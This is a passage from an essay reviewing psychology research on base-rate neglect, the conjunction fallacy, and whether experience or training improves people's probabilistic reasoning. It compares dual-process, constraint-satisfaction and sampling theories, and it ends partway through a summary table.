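Others may notice the base rate but not follow it. Researchers have found that people are slower and less confident when a base rate conflicts with a stereotype, even when they give the stereotyped answer. One objection is that these experiments asked people to reason carefully, so participants may have considered the base rate deliberately.

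In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the probability that someone belonged to a group. They told people to ignore the base rate and judge only by their beliefs on some problems, and to go by the statistics on others. They scored each estimate so that a higher number meant closer agreement with the instruction.

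With extreme base rates, such as 995 to 5, the average score was 83 when the base rate and the stereotype agreed and 61 when they conflicted. People also took about 1.4 seconds longer on the conflicting problems and were less confident. The effect of conflict was not reliably different when people were told to ignore the base rate, so the base rate seems to have influenced them anyway.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether conflict lowers scores when base rates are less extreme, but Zhu and colleagues found that it does. With base rates such as 700 to 300, scores were 67 without conflict and 57 with it. The researchers report the same kind of effect for small groups, such as 70 and 30.

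This is reasonable evidence that people find base rates hard to ignore, which is surprising if one thinks people neglect base rates altogether. It is weaker evidence that people process base rates quickly. Participants took six to eight seconds to respond even after seeing the parts of the problem one by one, and they had neither a deadline nor a pattern to remember. In the experiment with moderate base rates, they read the numbers before learning that they should ignore them. Zhu and colleagues infer speed by assuming that judging by belief is fast, so anything that affects such a judgment must also be fast.

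Using a base rate takes more than noticing that one group is larger. Even when the base rate influences someone's estimate, they may not have combined it correctly with the description.

### A new intuition or a fast rule

The English studies offer a similar explanation for their training effect. On this account, people already have some intuitive grasp of the principle, but the stereotype comes to mind more strongly until the principle is explained to them, after which the principle is the stronger of the two. This would fit newer dual-process theories, in which fast thinking can produce correct answers as well as biased ones.

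A person could also learn a short rule, such as "choose the larger group", and apply it in three seconds. Adults who know that 7 × 8 is 56 usually recall it at once, although they learned it as an explicit fact at school. Time pressure and a memory task make long calculations difficult, but a person could still use a rule this short.

The researchers gave two main arguments against this possibility. One was that trained people had not simply learned to choose whatever seemed less natural, because they continued to do well when the stereotype pointed to the right answer. This is a good argument against that rule, but it does not exclude the rule "choose the larger group", which also gives the right answer to those problems. On the conjunction problems, someone could likewise avoid every error by always choosing a description with only one part.

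They also argue that training did not improve answers to problems with an uninformative description, such as a young person drawn from a group of boys and girls. If people had learned to choose the larger group, they should have done so on these problems. But people usually have little trouble with them even without training, because no stereotype misleads them, so the training may have had little left to improve.

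Trained people's explanations also suggest that the rule was explicit. When the researchers in the base-rate study asked for a reason for the final answer, 35 of the 40 trained people who had answered correctly gave a correct one. In Dienes and Perner's terms, these people had more than a procedure. However, they gave their reasons without time pressure, after giving a considered answer, so they may have worked out a justification for something they first did without one. In the untrained group, 23 of the 32 correct answers also came with a correct reason.

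People may also have learned mainly which answer the researchers wanted from the explanations. Fong and colleagues checked for this by including a group that received only a definition, but the untrained groups here received no hint. Adding a group that read only "pay attention to the size of the groups" would make the comparison more informative.

Problems in which the smaller group is the right answer would better distinguish a sense of base rates from a fast rule. Suppose there are 600 businessmen and 400 firemen, and K has a trait that is four times as common among firemen. The odds are then 1,600 to 600 that K is a fireman, a probability of 73%. People who had learned to weigh the base rate against the description should tend to say "fireman", even in a hurry. Those who had learned to choose the larger group would say "businessman", overusing the base rate much as some of Fong's trainees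 overused sample size.

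## Whether experience improves answers to formal problems

Someone who fails the disease problem on paper could watch patients and count how many of those who test positive are ill. Her estimate would come close to 41% without Bayes' theorem or even the idea of a base rate. But if the disease becomes rarer, affecting only 5% of people, her estimate will be too high until she has seen enough new patients. Someone who understood how the base rate combines with the test result could work out the new answer, 17%, immediately.

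Experience can therefore improve people's answers without teaching them the rule behind those answers. Most experiments test only whether answers improve, but a few also change the problem afterwards to test whether people learned the rule.

### Simulated outcomes

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when people judge probabilities more accurately from experience than from description. They gave people with more and less statistical training seven well-known probability problems, including a conjunction problem, a Bayesian problem and the Monty Hall problem. Participants answered with and without watching a computer simulate the outcomes one at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, they report that even people with little training made accurate inferences after the simulation, and that many preferred it.

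What we can conclude from this about people's reasoning depends on what the simulation shows them. In the breast-screening problem, 7.8% of women who test positive have cancer. If each click shows one woman with a positive test, a participant will usually have seen between 5 and 11 women with cancer after 100 clicks. The participant's estimate will be rough, but much better than the 70% to 80% that most doctors gave. However, the programmer has already done the hardest part by showing only women who tested positive. If the simulation included women with negative tests, the participant would have to know to ignore them.

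In the second experiment, people used the results of a regression to make inferences about investments. A regression estimates an average relationship, such as how much people earn for each dollar they invest. Suppose an investment earns $50 on average, but individual results typically differ from that average by $100. If the results follow a bell curve, the investor will lose money about 31% of the time. An investor reading a table of results has to combine the two figures and know something about bell curves to work this out, while one watching simulated investments sees about three losses in every ten. Here too, participants with little statistical training made accurate inferences after the simulation.

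Armstrong and Spaniol (2017), in *Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results*, compared the two formats for medical tests. Younger and older adults estimated how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill and how likely someone with a negative result is to be well. Those who experienced the test's statistics gave more accurate estimates than those who read them. Armstrong and Spaniol describe this in their title as increased understanding, but a person who had only kept count of the cases would also give more accurate estimates.

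Experience can also mislead. In the experiments on choosing between gambles, many people drew so few outcomes that they never saw the rare one. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018), in *Experience and description*, add that people reasonably assume the future will resemble the past, which is not always true. They also think people learn from experience without noticing how, which can make it hard to form an accurate picture of the situation.

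### Cards on a table

In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) tested 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults in Berlin. Half of each age group read two conjunction problems and two Bayesian problems. The other half saw cards that showed the same information case by case. Everyone earned €1 for each correct answer.

In one Bayesian problem, 40% of the people in a town have hurt their hands in the cold. Of those, 90% wear gloves outside, and so do 40% of people with healthy hands. How likely is someone who wears gloves to have hurt hands? The correct answer is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24), or 60%. In the card version, an experimenter shuffled 25 cards, each showing one person, and laid them out one at a time. Ten people had hurt their hands, and 9 of them wore gloves. Of the 15 with healthy hands, 6 wore gloves. The correct answer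 was therefore 9 out of the 15 people wearing gloves.

One of the conjunction problems described Tim, who loves sport and collects soccer stickers. Children and adults who read the description ranked three statements by likelihood: Tim plays soccer, he plays an instrument, and he does both. Those who saw the cards were shown 20 boys like Tim, of whom 12 played soccer, 3 played an instrument and 2 did both. They then estimated how many of 100 such boys would fit each statement.

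The last column of the table comes from a pilot study with 10 children and 10 adults. They got the same four problems, presented as counts with a picture of all the cases, and nobody drew any cards.

| Problems | Read the problem | Saw the cards | Pilot with counts and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, adults | 18% | 79% | 75% |
| Bayesian, children | 3% | 53% | 50% |
| Conjunction, adults | 48% | 95% | 100% |
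| Conjunction, children | 19% | 84% | 75% |

These are very large improvements. Children who saw the cards did better than adults who read the problems, and Schulze and Hertwig rightly attribute this to the procedure, not to children being better reasoners. The children's score without cards may overstate their understanding. Only three of their answers to the written Bayesian problems were correct, and two of those came from children who seem to have subtracted the 40% from 100%, which happens to give the correct answer of 60%. These two children did the same on the other problem, where it gave the wrong answer.

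But the experiment varied more than experience. After laying out the cards, the experimenter told participants the totals as natural frequencies, and participants answered the Bayesian problems in the form "__ out of __". Both changes would have made the problems easier even without cards. The cards also stayed on the table, sorted into groups, so participants could recount them and did not have to remember anything. Adults who read the problems worked alone, while those with cards had an experimenter who read the problems aloud and took questions. Which version an adult got depended on whether an experimenter was free.

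The pilot suggests that seeing the cases one by one added little. It had only ten people per group, and its scores are somewhat inflated because Schulze and Hertwig chose these four problems partly for how well people did on them in the pilot. Still, the scores are so close to those with cards that most of the benefit could come from counts and visible groups, which would fit the nested-sets explanation of why natural frequencies help. Schulze and Hertwig say future research should compare static pictures with sequential experience.

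Reani, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, found that people were more likely to solve a Bayesian problem when its numbers were close to those they reported from their own lives. They may reason better about familiar figures, or they may already know roughly what the answer should be. In the second case, experience would help only with familiar numbers.

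### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Esponda and colleagues avoided several of these problems by giving two groups the same kind of experience and asking for answers in the same form. They kept the figures from the disease problem but replaced ill people with successful projects. Participants stated how likely a project was to be a success if it tested positive (correct answer 41%) and if it tested negative (4%). They then learned the test result for a randomly chosen project and whether that project was a success.

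This went on for 200 rounds, and the screen listed all past results. One group of 64 students knew from the start that 15 of the 100 projects were successes and that the test was 80% accurate. Another 64 knew neither figure and could learn only from the results.

In the first round, 56% of the informed students answered 80% and 20%, which ignores the base rate completely, and only 5% gave the correct answers. The informed students' average answer for a positive test was 64% in the first round and still 54% after 200 rounds. The uninformed students started at 60%, which was little more than a guess, and finished at 46%. The informed students therefore ended up further from the correct answer than the uninformed students, even though they could have calculated it exactly in the first round.

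The record on the screen was clear enough for students to correct their answers. In 200 rounds, a student would see about 58 positive tests, and about 24 of those projects would succeed. If 80% were the right answer, about 46 would succeed.

The informed students averaged 54%, but their answers were split. In the last round, 34% of them still gave answers within 10 percentage points of those that ignore the base rate, while 36% gave answers within 10 points of the frequencies they had seen. Among the uninformed students, 59% came that close to the frequencies. The difference between the groups came from the informed students who had ignored the base rate in the first round. The other informed students finished about as close to the right answer as the uninformed students did.

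### Why the stated numbers got in the way

Esponda and colleagues suspected that these students were too confident in their first answer to learn from the results. They tested this with more groups, all of which also went through 200 rounds. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel give the group sizes in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*.

| What participants had, besides the results | People | Average answer for a positive test after 200 rounds |
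|---|---|---|
| Base rate and accuracy | 64 | 54% |
| Neither figure | 64 | 46% |
| Both figures, and a message if their first answers were wrong | 70 | 43% |
| Both figures, and a running table of results | 59 | 44% |
| Neither figure, and a running table of results | 59 | 41% |

The message told people only that their answers were incorrect, without explaining why or giving the right ones, but it was enough to close the gap. People who had started by ignoring the base rate finished at 45% and the rest at 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people who ignored the base rate at first were able to learn from the results once they had a reason to doubt themselves. The people who received the message came from a different campus, but their first answers were similar to those of the original informed group.

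The running table counted how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred. It also gave the percentage of successes among positive tests, which participants had to type back every 20 rounds. This left them with almost nothing to calculate. Even so, 8% of the informed people in this condition gave the 80% and 20% answers in both the first and last rounds.

In another experiment, people could at any point lock in their answers for all remaining rounds, but doing so didn't let them leave early. Only half of the informed people chose to see more than 20 rounds of results, compared with 94% of the uninformed.

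Locking in early is sensible for someone who has worked out the right answer, so it is not always a sign of inattention. But 12 people gave the answers that ignore the base rate and kept them for all 200 rounds, locking them in after 61 rounds on average. By then they would have seen about 18 positive tests, of which only 7 or so were successes, which is a fair amount of evidence against their answers.

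To separate confidence from attention, Esponda and colleagues used a simple model in which a person's answer is a weighted average:

answer = w × first answer + (1 − w) × observed frequency

w = c / (c + a × n)

Here n is the number of positive tests she has seen. Her confidence, c, is the number of observed cases that would carry as much weight with her as her first answer. Her attention, a, is the fraction of the cases she effectively takes in. The estimates were c = 4.2 and a = 0.10 for informed people, and c = 2.2 and a = 0.18 for uninformed people.

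With 58 positive tests, the model predicts that informed people will still give their first answer a weight of 0.42 and finish at 51%, while uninformed people will give theirs a weight of 0.17 and finish at 44%. If informed people had paid as much attention as uninformed people, they would have finished at 48%, and if they had been as unsure of themselves, at 47%. Each change closes about half the gap between the groups, which fits the researchers' conclusion that confidence and attention matter about equally. Because the model describes averages, it does not capture the split between people who learned and people who barely changed their answers.

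The same thing happened in a different kind of problem. A participant and a computer each voted for a safe option that paid $6 or a risky one that paid $10 or nothing, and the risky option won only if both voted for it. The computer voted for it only when it would pay $10, so the participant could never lose by always voting for it. Most people missed this at first and chose according to how much risk they liked. After 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the rules voted for the risky option, compared with 75% of those who had not been told the payoffs or how the computer voted.

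Esponda and colleagues then described the options in a deliberately complicated way, which made people who knew the rules less sure of their first choice. The gap almost disappeared: in the last round, 70% of the people who knew the rules chose correctly, compared with 73% of those who did not. This supports the confidence explanation, since a harder description should otherwise have made learning harder.

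### A final problem with new numbers

The uninformed students gave better answers after 200 rounds, but not necessarily because they understood the problem better. Esponda and colleagues tested this by giving both original groups a new problem. Beforehand, they showed each student a table of 1,000 results, 200 that the student had already seen and 800 simulated ones. They then showed the percentages too and had students type them in. By this point, almost everyone in both groups gave answers close to 41% and 4%.

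In the new problem, 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. Both groups were told these figures, and each student answered once without feedback. The correct answers come from the same calculation as before:

success if positive = (0.95 × 0.85) / (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15) = 99%

success if negative = (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 77%

The second answer is surprising at first, but successes are so common that most projects that fail the test are successful ones it misclassified. Someone who ignores the base rate would answer 85% and 15%.

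The students who had known the original figures did better on a new problem, although they had learned less from the 200 rounds. Of these students, 25% gave answers within 5 points of 85% and 15%, compared with 47% of those who had not known the figures. The first group's answers were also closer to the correct ones overall.

The previously informed students carried over only part of what they had learned. Their answers averaged 85% for a positive test and 41% for a negative one. The 41% is less than halfway from the answer that ignores the base rate to the correct answer of 77%.

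In the original problem, both correct answers are lower than the ones people give when they ignore the base rate, so students could have learned simply to give lower answers. That would have made their answers worse in the new problem, where ignoring the base rate makes both answers too low. Some students must therefore have learned something about the base rate itself, although a few who gave up and answered 50% would also have raised the average answer for a negative test result.

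The result is hard to explain if people learn the rule by seeing enough cases. Both groups saw the same kind of results and ended up with nearly the same answers to the first problem. The uninformed students could have worked out from the table that about 15% of projects were successes. Yet nearly half of them ignored the base rate as soon as they had to start from stated figures, close to the 56% of informed students who did so in their first round.

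Unlike the others, the informed students had made a calculation that turned out to be wrong, so they could compare their 80% with the 41% in the table and ask what they had left out. They had also spent 200 rounds on a problem with stated figures, while the others were seeing one for the first time, so part of their advantage may be ordinary practice. Either way, the benefit came from combining experience with a formal problem, and it is not evidence that an intuitive sense of frequencies turns into formal skill without help.

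Esponda and colleagues describe two older experiments that also showed limits to what people carry over. Lindeman and colleagues (1988) gave people 16 versions of the problem about engineers and lawyers and told them what their answers should have been. People's estimates improved, but they did no better on a different kind of problem in which people tend to ignore base rates. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1982) found that people used a base rate after seeing cases that showed both the condition and the test result. Others saw 100 cases that showed only how common the condition was, and read how accurate the test was. They still had to combine the two themselves, and they did not use the base rate successfully.

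### Learning what to do without learning why

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that is empty and offers to let her switch. Her first door has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the host can always open an empty door, so this chance does not change. Switching therefore wins two times out of three, though most people think it makes no difference.

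Practice improves answers only slowly. According to National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma*, people in one long experiment had stopped improving by the end and were switching on only about two-thirds of trials, while pigeons came close to always switching.

In *Epiphany Learning for Bayesian Updating*, Chen and Wang (2010) had people practise first with 100 doors. If the host opens 98 of them, switching wins 99% of the time, so a player who never switches loses almost every round. When these people moved on to three doors, they switched more than 80% of the time on average.

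This is transfer between problems with different numbers, and the effect is stronger than practice with three doors usually produces. But the right action is the same in both versions, so a player could carry over the habit of switching without knowing that it now gives her a two in three chance of winning. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, a review, concludes that extended practice or high stakes can correct people's choices, but that people need explicit instruction to overcome the mistaken intuition. *Bayesian probability estimates are not necessary to make choices satisfying Bayes' rule* makes a similar point about a computer game in which 60 students in Warsaw collected precious items. Their choices agreed with Bayes' theorem on an average of 4.6 out of 8 problems, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

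An experimenter could change the host's behavior to test whether players in the Monty Hall problem understand why switching helps or have only learned to do it. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random and it happens to be empty, the player's first door and the remaining one are equally likely to hide the prize. Players who had only learned to switch would still expect to gain by it, while those who understood the original problem could see why switching no longer helps.

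## Theories of one process and theories of two

A person can learn to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem without learning why switching helps. This may be because habits and reasons come from two different processes and practice trained only one, or because they come from a single process and practice gave it too little information. Psychologists have proposed theories of both types, which can usefully be compared by what they predict about whether a skill transfers from one task to another. However, a skill could fail to transfer even with a single process if the two tasks provide different information.

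### Fast answers and slow corrections

Dual-process theories distinguish intuitive thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberate thinking, which is slow and takes more effort. In the older and better-known version, intuition supplies an answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. In the problem about Person K, for example, people immediately think of a fireman and have to overrule that thought to take account of the base rate.

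On this version, a lesson in probability gives people a rule to use when they deliberate. It should soon improve their considered answers, but their first answers should improve only after long practice has made the rule automatic. In the two-response experiments, however, a few minutes of explanation greatly improved first answers.

The psychologist Wim De Neys has revised the theory in a way that fits this result. In his version, a problem can trigger several intuitions at once, and some of them follow logical or statistical principles. The strongest intuition becomes the first answer. When two are about equally strong, people feel unsure and start to deliberate. A formal rule can therefore become intuitive to someone who knows it well. But there is no obvious reason why learning about base rates would strengthen an intuition about conjunctions, and in the training experiments it did not.

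The main difficulty for the revision is measuring the strength of an intuition separately from the answers it is supposed to explain. If a lesson improves people's first answers, one can say that it strengthened the right intuition, and if it doesn't, one can say that it failed to strengthen it. The revision's prediction about people who give the stereotyped answer is easier to disprove. They should be slower and less confident when a base rate conflicts with the stereotype, and they are.

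Dividing the mind in two also leaves open which part is good at statistics. Schulze and Hertwig point out that the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik arrived at a similar division from research on infants, suggesting that babies' unconscious statistical ability may be completely separate from adults' conscious reasoning. Gopnik credits intuition, which Kahneman blamed for most errors, with the competence that adults seem to lack.

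### Properties that do not line up

Dual-process theorists have tended to describe intuition as fast, effortless, unconscious, associative and able to handle many things at once, and deliberation as slow, effortful, conscious, rule-based and step by step. Critics, including Keren and Schul and also Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, object that the properties in each list do not reliably occur together. Five properties with two values each can combine in 32 ways, and a two-process theory requires most thinking to fall into just two of them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer add that the same rule can underlie both an intuitive judgment and a deliberate one.

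Some of the abilities in earlier experiments seem to mix features of intuitive and formal reasoning. After training on base rates, people who answered correctly did so quickly, yet most could state the principle. Fielders can't describe how they adjust their running, but they may be following a rule.

Defenders can reply that one or two of the properties define the processes and the rest are only typical. This is reasonable, but if the properties can occur separately, we can infer little from an answer's speed about whether it was unconscious or followed a rule.

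### One network for both modes

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested whether people who deliberate go through different steps from people who decide intuitively, or the same steps more thoroughly. In an online experiment, 128 people chose between two hypothetical stocks in each of 60 problems. They saw what four experts predicted for each stock and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told 67 of them to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

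| Expert | Past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | Good | Good |
| 2 | 79% | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 73% | Good | Bad |
| 4 | 63% | Good | Bad |

Someone who follows the most accurate expert with a preference will choose B. Someone who counts favourable predictions will choose A, and so will someone who weights them by how far each expert's accuracy exceeds 50%. If the experts make their errors independently and neither stock starts out as the favourite, Bayes' theorem gives:

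odds on A = (0.73 / 0.27) × (0.63 / 0.37) / (0.79 / 0.21) = 1.22

That is a probability of 55%, so A is slightly better.

Forst and Glöckner propose a parallel constraint satisfaction network, a simulation that weighs all the evidence at once, as a possible common mechanism. It has a node for each expert and each stock. Activation flows to the experts, more of it to the accurate ones, and then to the stocks. A good forecast raises a stock's activation, a bad one lowers it, and the two stocks suppress each other. Activation also flows back, so experts who favour the leading stock gain influence. The network updates in cycles until the activation levels stop changing. The more active stock is the predicted choice, the number of cycles predicts how long a person will take to choose, and the gap between the stocks' activation levels predicts how confident she will be.

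The strength of an expert's connection is (accuracy − 0.5)^P, where P varies from person to person. If P is 1, an expert who is right 80% of the time counts twice as much as one who is right 65% of the time. If P is 1.9, the first expert counts 3.7 times as much. In simulations, the network's choices were closest to the Bayesian ones when P was 1.9. A person could therefore make choices close to those given by Bayes' theorem without multiplying odds.

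The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per problem and chose the Bayesian answer 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group. If deliberation were a separate process, more people in the deliberate group should have followed step-by-step rules. The network best described 63% of the intuitive group and 54% of the deliberate group, while a weighted sum best described 24% and 33%. These differences are in the direction a theory of two processes predicts, but they could easily be due to chance.

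The decision times and confidence ratings are better evidence for the network. People decided faster when one stock was clearly better, whereas someone who adds up every forecast should take equally long on every problem. The network also predicted times and confidence better in the deliberate group than in the intuitive one, which would be odd if deliberation had replaced it. Participants in the deliberate group rated their own strategies as slower and more conscious, but both groups rated theirs as about equally rule-based.

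This experiment covers only part of the question about intuitive and formal statistics. All participants saw the experts' accuracy in numerical form, even the intuitive group took more than five seconds, and nobody had to state a probability. Forst and Glöckner accept that other tasks might involve different processes.

On their account, anyone who learns to weigh experts better should do so in both quick and slow decisions. The theory's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain how people find the structure of a problem before the weighing starts. Someone who fails the disease problem usually has the right figures but doesn't see which groups of patients to compare, while the network starts from a problem that already has the right structure.

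### Two routes for information

Schulze and Hertwig divide statistical thinking by whether people get the information through experience or symbolic description. They argue that the two may engage "systematically distinct cognitive processes". They treat them as ends of a scale, with natural frequencies in between, because these summaries keep some features of the original cases. They predict that, other things being equal, people will reason better the closer a task is to experience. This suggests that what people learn from cases will transfer poorly to a written problem unless the problem also resembles a set of cases.

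Schulze and Hertwig consider several other reasons why infants and animals might look better at statistics than adults. The simplest is that infants and animals are given easier tasks. Schulze and Hertwig reply that people of the same age do better when they see cases one by one than when they read a summary, even when both problems require the same principle. They add that seeing cases one by one should, if anything, strain memory more.

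Infants' looking times might also reveal knowledge that they could not use in an explicit answer. This can explain only part of the contrast, though, because the apes had to choose a fist and Edwards's participants had to state probabilities. Finally, children may reason differently from adults. Some biases require knowledge that people acquire as they grow up. A child with no stereotype of a feminist or a bank teller, for example, has little reason to make the usual error in the Linda problem.

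These are mostly good replies to the idea that any one rival explains everything, but they do less to show that experience uses a different process. Schulze and Hertwig list easier computation as one benefit of experience, since someone who has drawn from two options can compare the averages of what she saw. In the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues, people chose the option with the better average in 89% of cases if their draws had missed some outcome, and in 66% if they had seen every outcome. Both figures come from experience, so much of the benefit seems to depend on how hard the comparison is.

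Another proposed benefit is that changes in the body or mood can serve as a memory of experience. An animal that bases its actions on its energy reserves can survive almost as well as one that keeps track of every meal and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. This would be a real difference in process, but people don't use bodily states such as hunger to solve the disease problem.

Schulze and Hertwig warn that calling experience "easier" only redescribes the data unless someone specifies what makes it easier. Their own distinction has a similar problem, because experience can include practice, feedback, visible cases and simpler arithmetic, and an improvement due to any of these can count as support for the thesis. They also note that when researchers match the difficulty of the tasks, little difference in performance may remain.

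Some errors persist despite experience, or even come from it. Many people think a coin is more likely to land tails after three heads, an error called the gambler's fallacy. Schulze and Hertwig describe Hahn and Warren's explanation. In 20 tosses, four heads in a row and three heads followed by a tail occur equally often on average. But runs of four heads tend to overlap and bunch together, so a person has a 52% chance of seeing none, compared with a 25% chance of never seeing three heads followed by a tail. She could remember her experience accurately and still form a false belief about coins.

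### A small mental sample

The Bayesian sampler starts from samples like these. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stand might remember one throw, which succeeded. The success rate in her sample is 100%, but it would be rash to conclude that she can't miss. According to the model, she allows for this by combining her sample with a prior:

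estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

N is the number of mental samples, S is the number of successes among them, and b is the strength of the prior. The prior works as if she had also seen b successes and b failures. If b is 1, her single successful throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%.

If p is the probability that she would reach with unlimited samples, her average estimate is:

average estimate = [N × p + b] / (N + 2b)

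This is a weighted average of p and 50%. It produces conservatism, meaning that estimates are too low for very likely events and too high for very unlikely ones. On this account, conservatism is sensible because it makes estimates from small samples more accurate overall.

The same caution can produce the conjunction fallacy. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction, because they have to check two things about each imagined case. Suppose that someone's knowledge of people like Linda implies a 5% chance that she is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller, and that b is 1.

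| | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with unlimited samples | 5% | 4% |
| Mental samples | 10 | 4 |
| Average estimate | (0.5 + 1) / 12 = 12.5% | (0.16 + 1) / 6 = 19.3% |

If she draws a new sample for each judgment, she will rate the feminist bank teller as more probable about two times in three, and as less probable only 7% of the time. If she drew ten samples for both, her average estimate for the feminist bank teller would be 11.7%, which is correctly below her average for the bank teller. The error should also become rare when the single event is much more likely than the conjunction. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller were 50%, the average estimate for it would also be 50%, far above the 19.3% for the feminist bank teller. Experiments have found that people sometimes commit the fallacy less often than they would by chance, which the model allows.

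The model also predicts that estimates for "icy" and "not icy" will total 100% on average, because the pull towards 50% raises one as much as it lowers the other. Estimates for "icy and frosty" and "icy but not frosty" should together exceed the estimate for "icy", by an average of b / (N + 2b) if all the samples are the same size. With a sample size of ten and a b of 1, that is about 8 percentage points. People's judgments follow both patterns.

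However, Costello and Watts had already predicted these patterns from a simpler assumption. In their model, people use the plain success rate in their samples but misread each case with probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × p + d, which matches the sampler's if d = b / (N + 2b). The same averages could therefore come from a sensible allowance for small samples or from a faulty memory.

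The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy if it is frosty. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students for such estimates and found that the sampler best described 68% of the students and the noise model 31%. With 84 other students and less closely related kinds of weather, the figures were 62% and 38%. But when the researchers tried to explain the full spread of each student's answers, not just the averages, the sampler had an advantage only if the mental samples were small.

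*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to choices, confidence and response times. *The samplr package* describes software for sampling models and lists other patterns these models reproduce, such as lower estimates when a question mentions unlikely examples. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* presents the original sampler as only one possible explanation of how people with more consistent judgments could also have more accurate ones.

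A sampling process could connect abilities that otherwise look unrelated. Many of the apes' choices fitted a strategy of picturing one draw from each jar, which is sampling with a sample size of one. The theory also predicts fairly clearly that having more cases to remember should improve a person's judgments about those events, whether she bets or states a number. It should not teach her how to combine a new base rate with a test result. This fits the students who gave good answers after 200 rounds of feedback and then ignored the base rate in a problem with new figures.

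The most common wrong answer to the disease problem, 80%, is harder to explain with the sampling model. The right answer is 41%. If people sample from patients who test positive, the model's average answer is a weighted average of 41% and 50%, which cannot exceed 50% whatever N and b are. People might sample from ill patients by mistake, but then most of the error comes from misunderstanding the question, which the model does not explain.

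The Linda problem is also hard for this theory to explain, because people commit the fallacy more often when they choose between the two statements than when they estimate each probability. Someone comparing the statements could easily use the same imagined women for both, and would then never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only the tallies from their samples, and may draw fewer samples when they don't have to give a number. They also allow that people may use a separate kind of reasoning for coins and dice, so their one-process theory may need a second process.

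### One distortion for every probability

In 2012 Zhang and Maloney proposed a rule for how people distort probabilities and frequencies in perception, action and choice. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and states that the perceived log-odds are a straight-line function of the true ones. In terms of odds, this means:

perceived odds = (true odds)^γ × (anchor odds)^(1 − γ)

The anchor is a probability that the person perceives correctly. Suppose it is 50%, so the anchor odds are 1. If γ is 0.6, a probability of 10% seems like 21% and one of 90% seems like 79%. If γ is 1.3, the same two probabilities seem like 5% and 95%.

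The rule can therefore describe both the usual distortion of stated probabilities and the opposite distortion that Wu and colleagues found with pointing. It does this by changing γ, but nothing in the rule determines when γ should be above or below 1. Without a theory of γ, the rule makes no definite prediction about transfer, since a person could have a different γ and anchor in every task. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) calls such formulas "primarily descriptive".

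*The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, from Zhang's laboratory, proposes a mechanism in which the brain represents probabilities on a log-odds scale with a limited range, so it cannot tell extremely small probabilities apart. In the model, as Tong and colleagues describe it, the brain also pulls each probability towards an anchor, most strongly near 50%.

Tong and colleagues try to derive the distortion instead of assuming its shape. In their model, the brain turns a probability into a noisy internal signal and then makes the best estimate it can from the signal and a prior. They show that, when the noise is small, the average error has three sources:

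- *The ends of the scale.* No probability lies below 0% or above 100%, so estimates near either end tend to move inwards.
- *Uneven precision.* Estimates move away from the parts of the scale that the brain represents most precisely.
- *The prior.* Estimates move towards probabilities that are common in the task.

Uneven precision can produce the familiar distortion by itself. Suppose the internal scale is log-odds, which is about 25 times as sensitive to a small change at 1% as at 50%. A signal that suggests 10% could have come from a somewhat lower or a somewhat higher probability. The scale is coarser on the higher side, so a wider range of higher probabilities could have produced the signal, and the best estimate moves up. The size of this shift is proportional to:

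p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)

The shift is positive below 50%, negative above it, and zero at 0%, 50% and 100%. It is largest at about 21% and 79%. Tong and colleagues argue that the usual distortion therefore implies greater precision near both ends of the scale, even if the scale is not exactly log-odds.

They tested this on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a picture were a certain colour. The best model let the data determine the precision at each point. It did much better than a model with equal precision everywhere, and precision was highest near 0% and 100%. The same shape appeared when people priced lotteries and chose between gambles. In a new experiment in which two ranges of percentages were especially common, people's priors changed to match, but the shape of the precision did not.

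This suggests that people starting a new task should quickly learn which probabilities are common in it, while the underlying scale stays the same. The theory has difficulty with the opposite distortion in Wu and colleagues' pointing task, which would require the brain to be most precise around 50% or to expect mostly extreme probabilities. Part of that distortion might also come from people misjudging their chances of hitting the bars. The theory covers how people represent a single probability, so it does not explain how they combine three of them in the disease problem.

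### Predictions and redescriptions

The next table lists, for each theory, a result that would count against it and whether anyone has found it.

| Theory | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Older dual-process theory | A short lesson improves first answers | Found for base rates and conjunctions |
| De Neys's revision | People who follow a stereotype show no sign of noticing the base rate | They are slower and less confident |
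| Constraint satisfaction | People switch to step-by-step rules when they deliberate | No reliable switch in one task |
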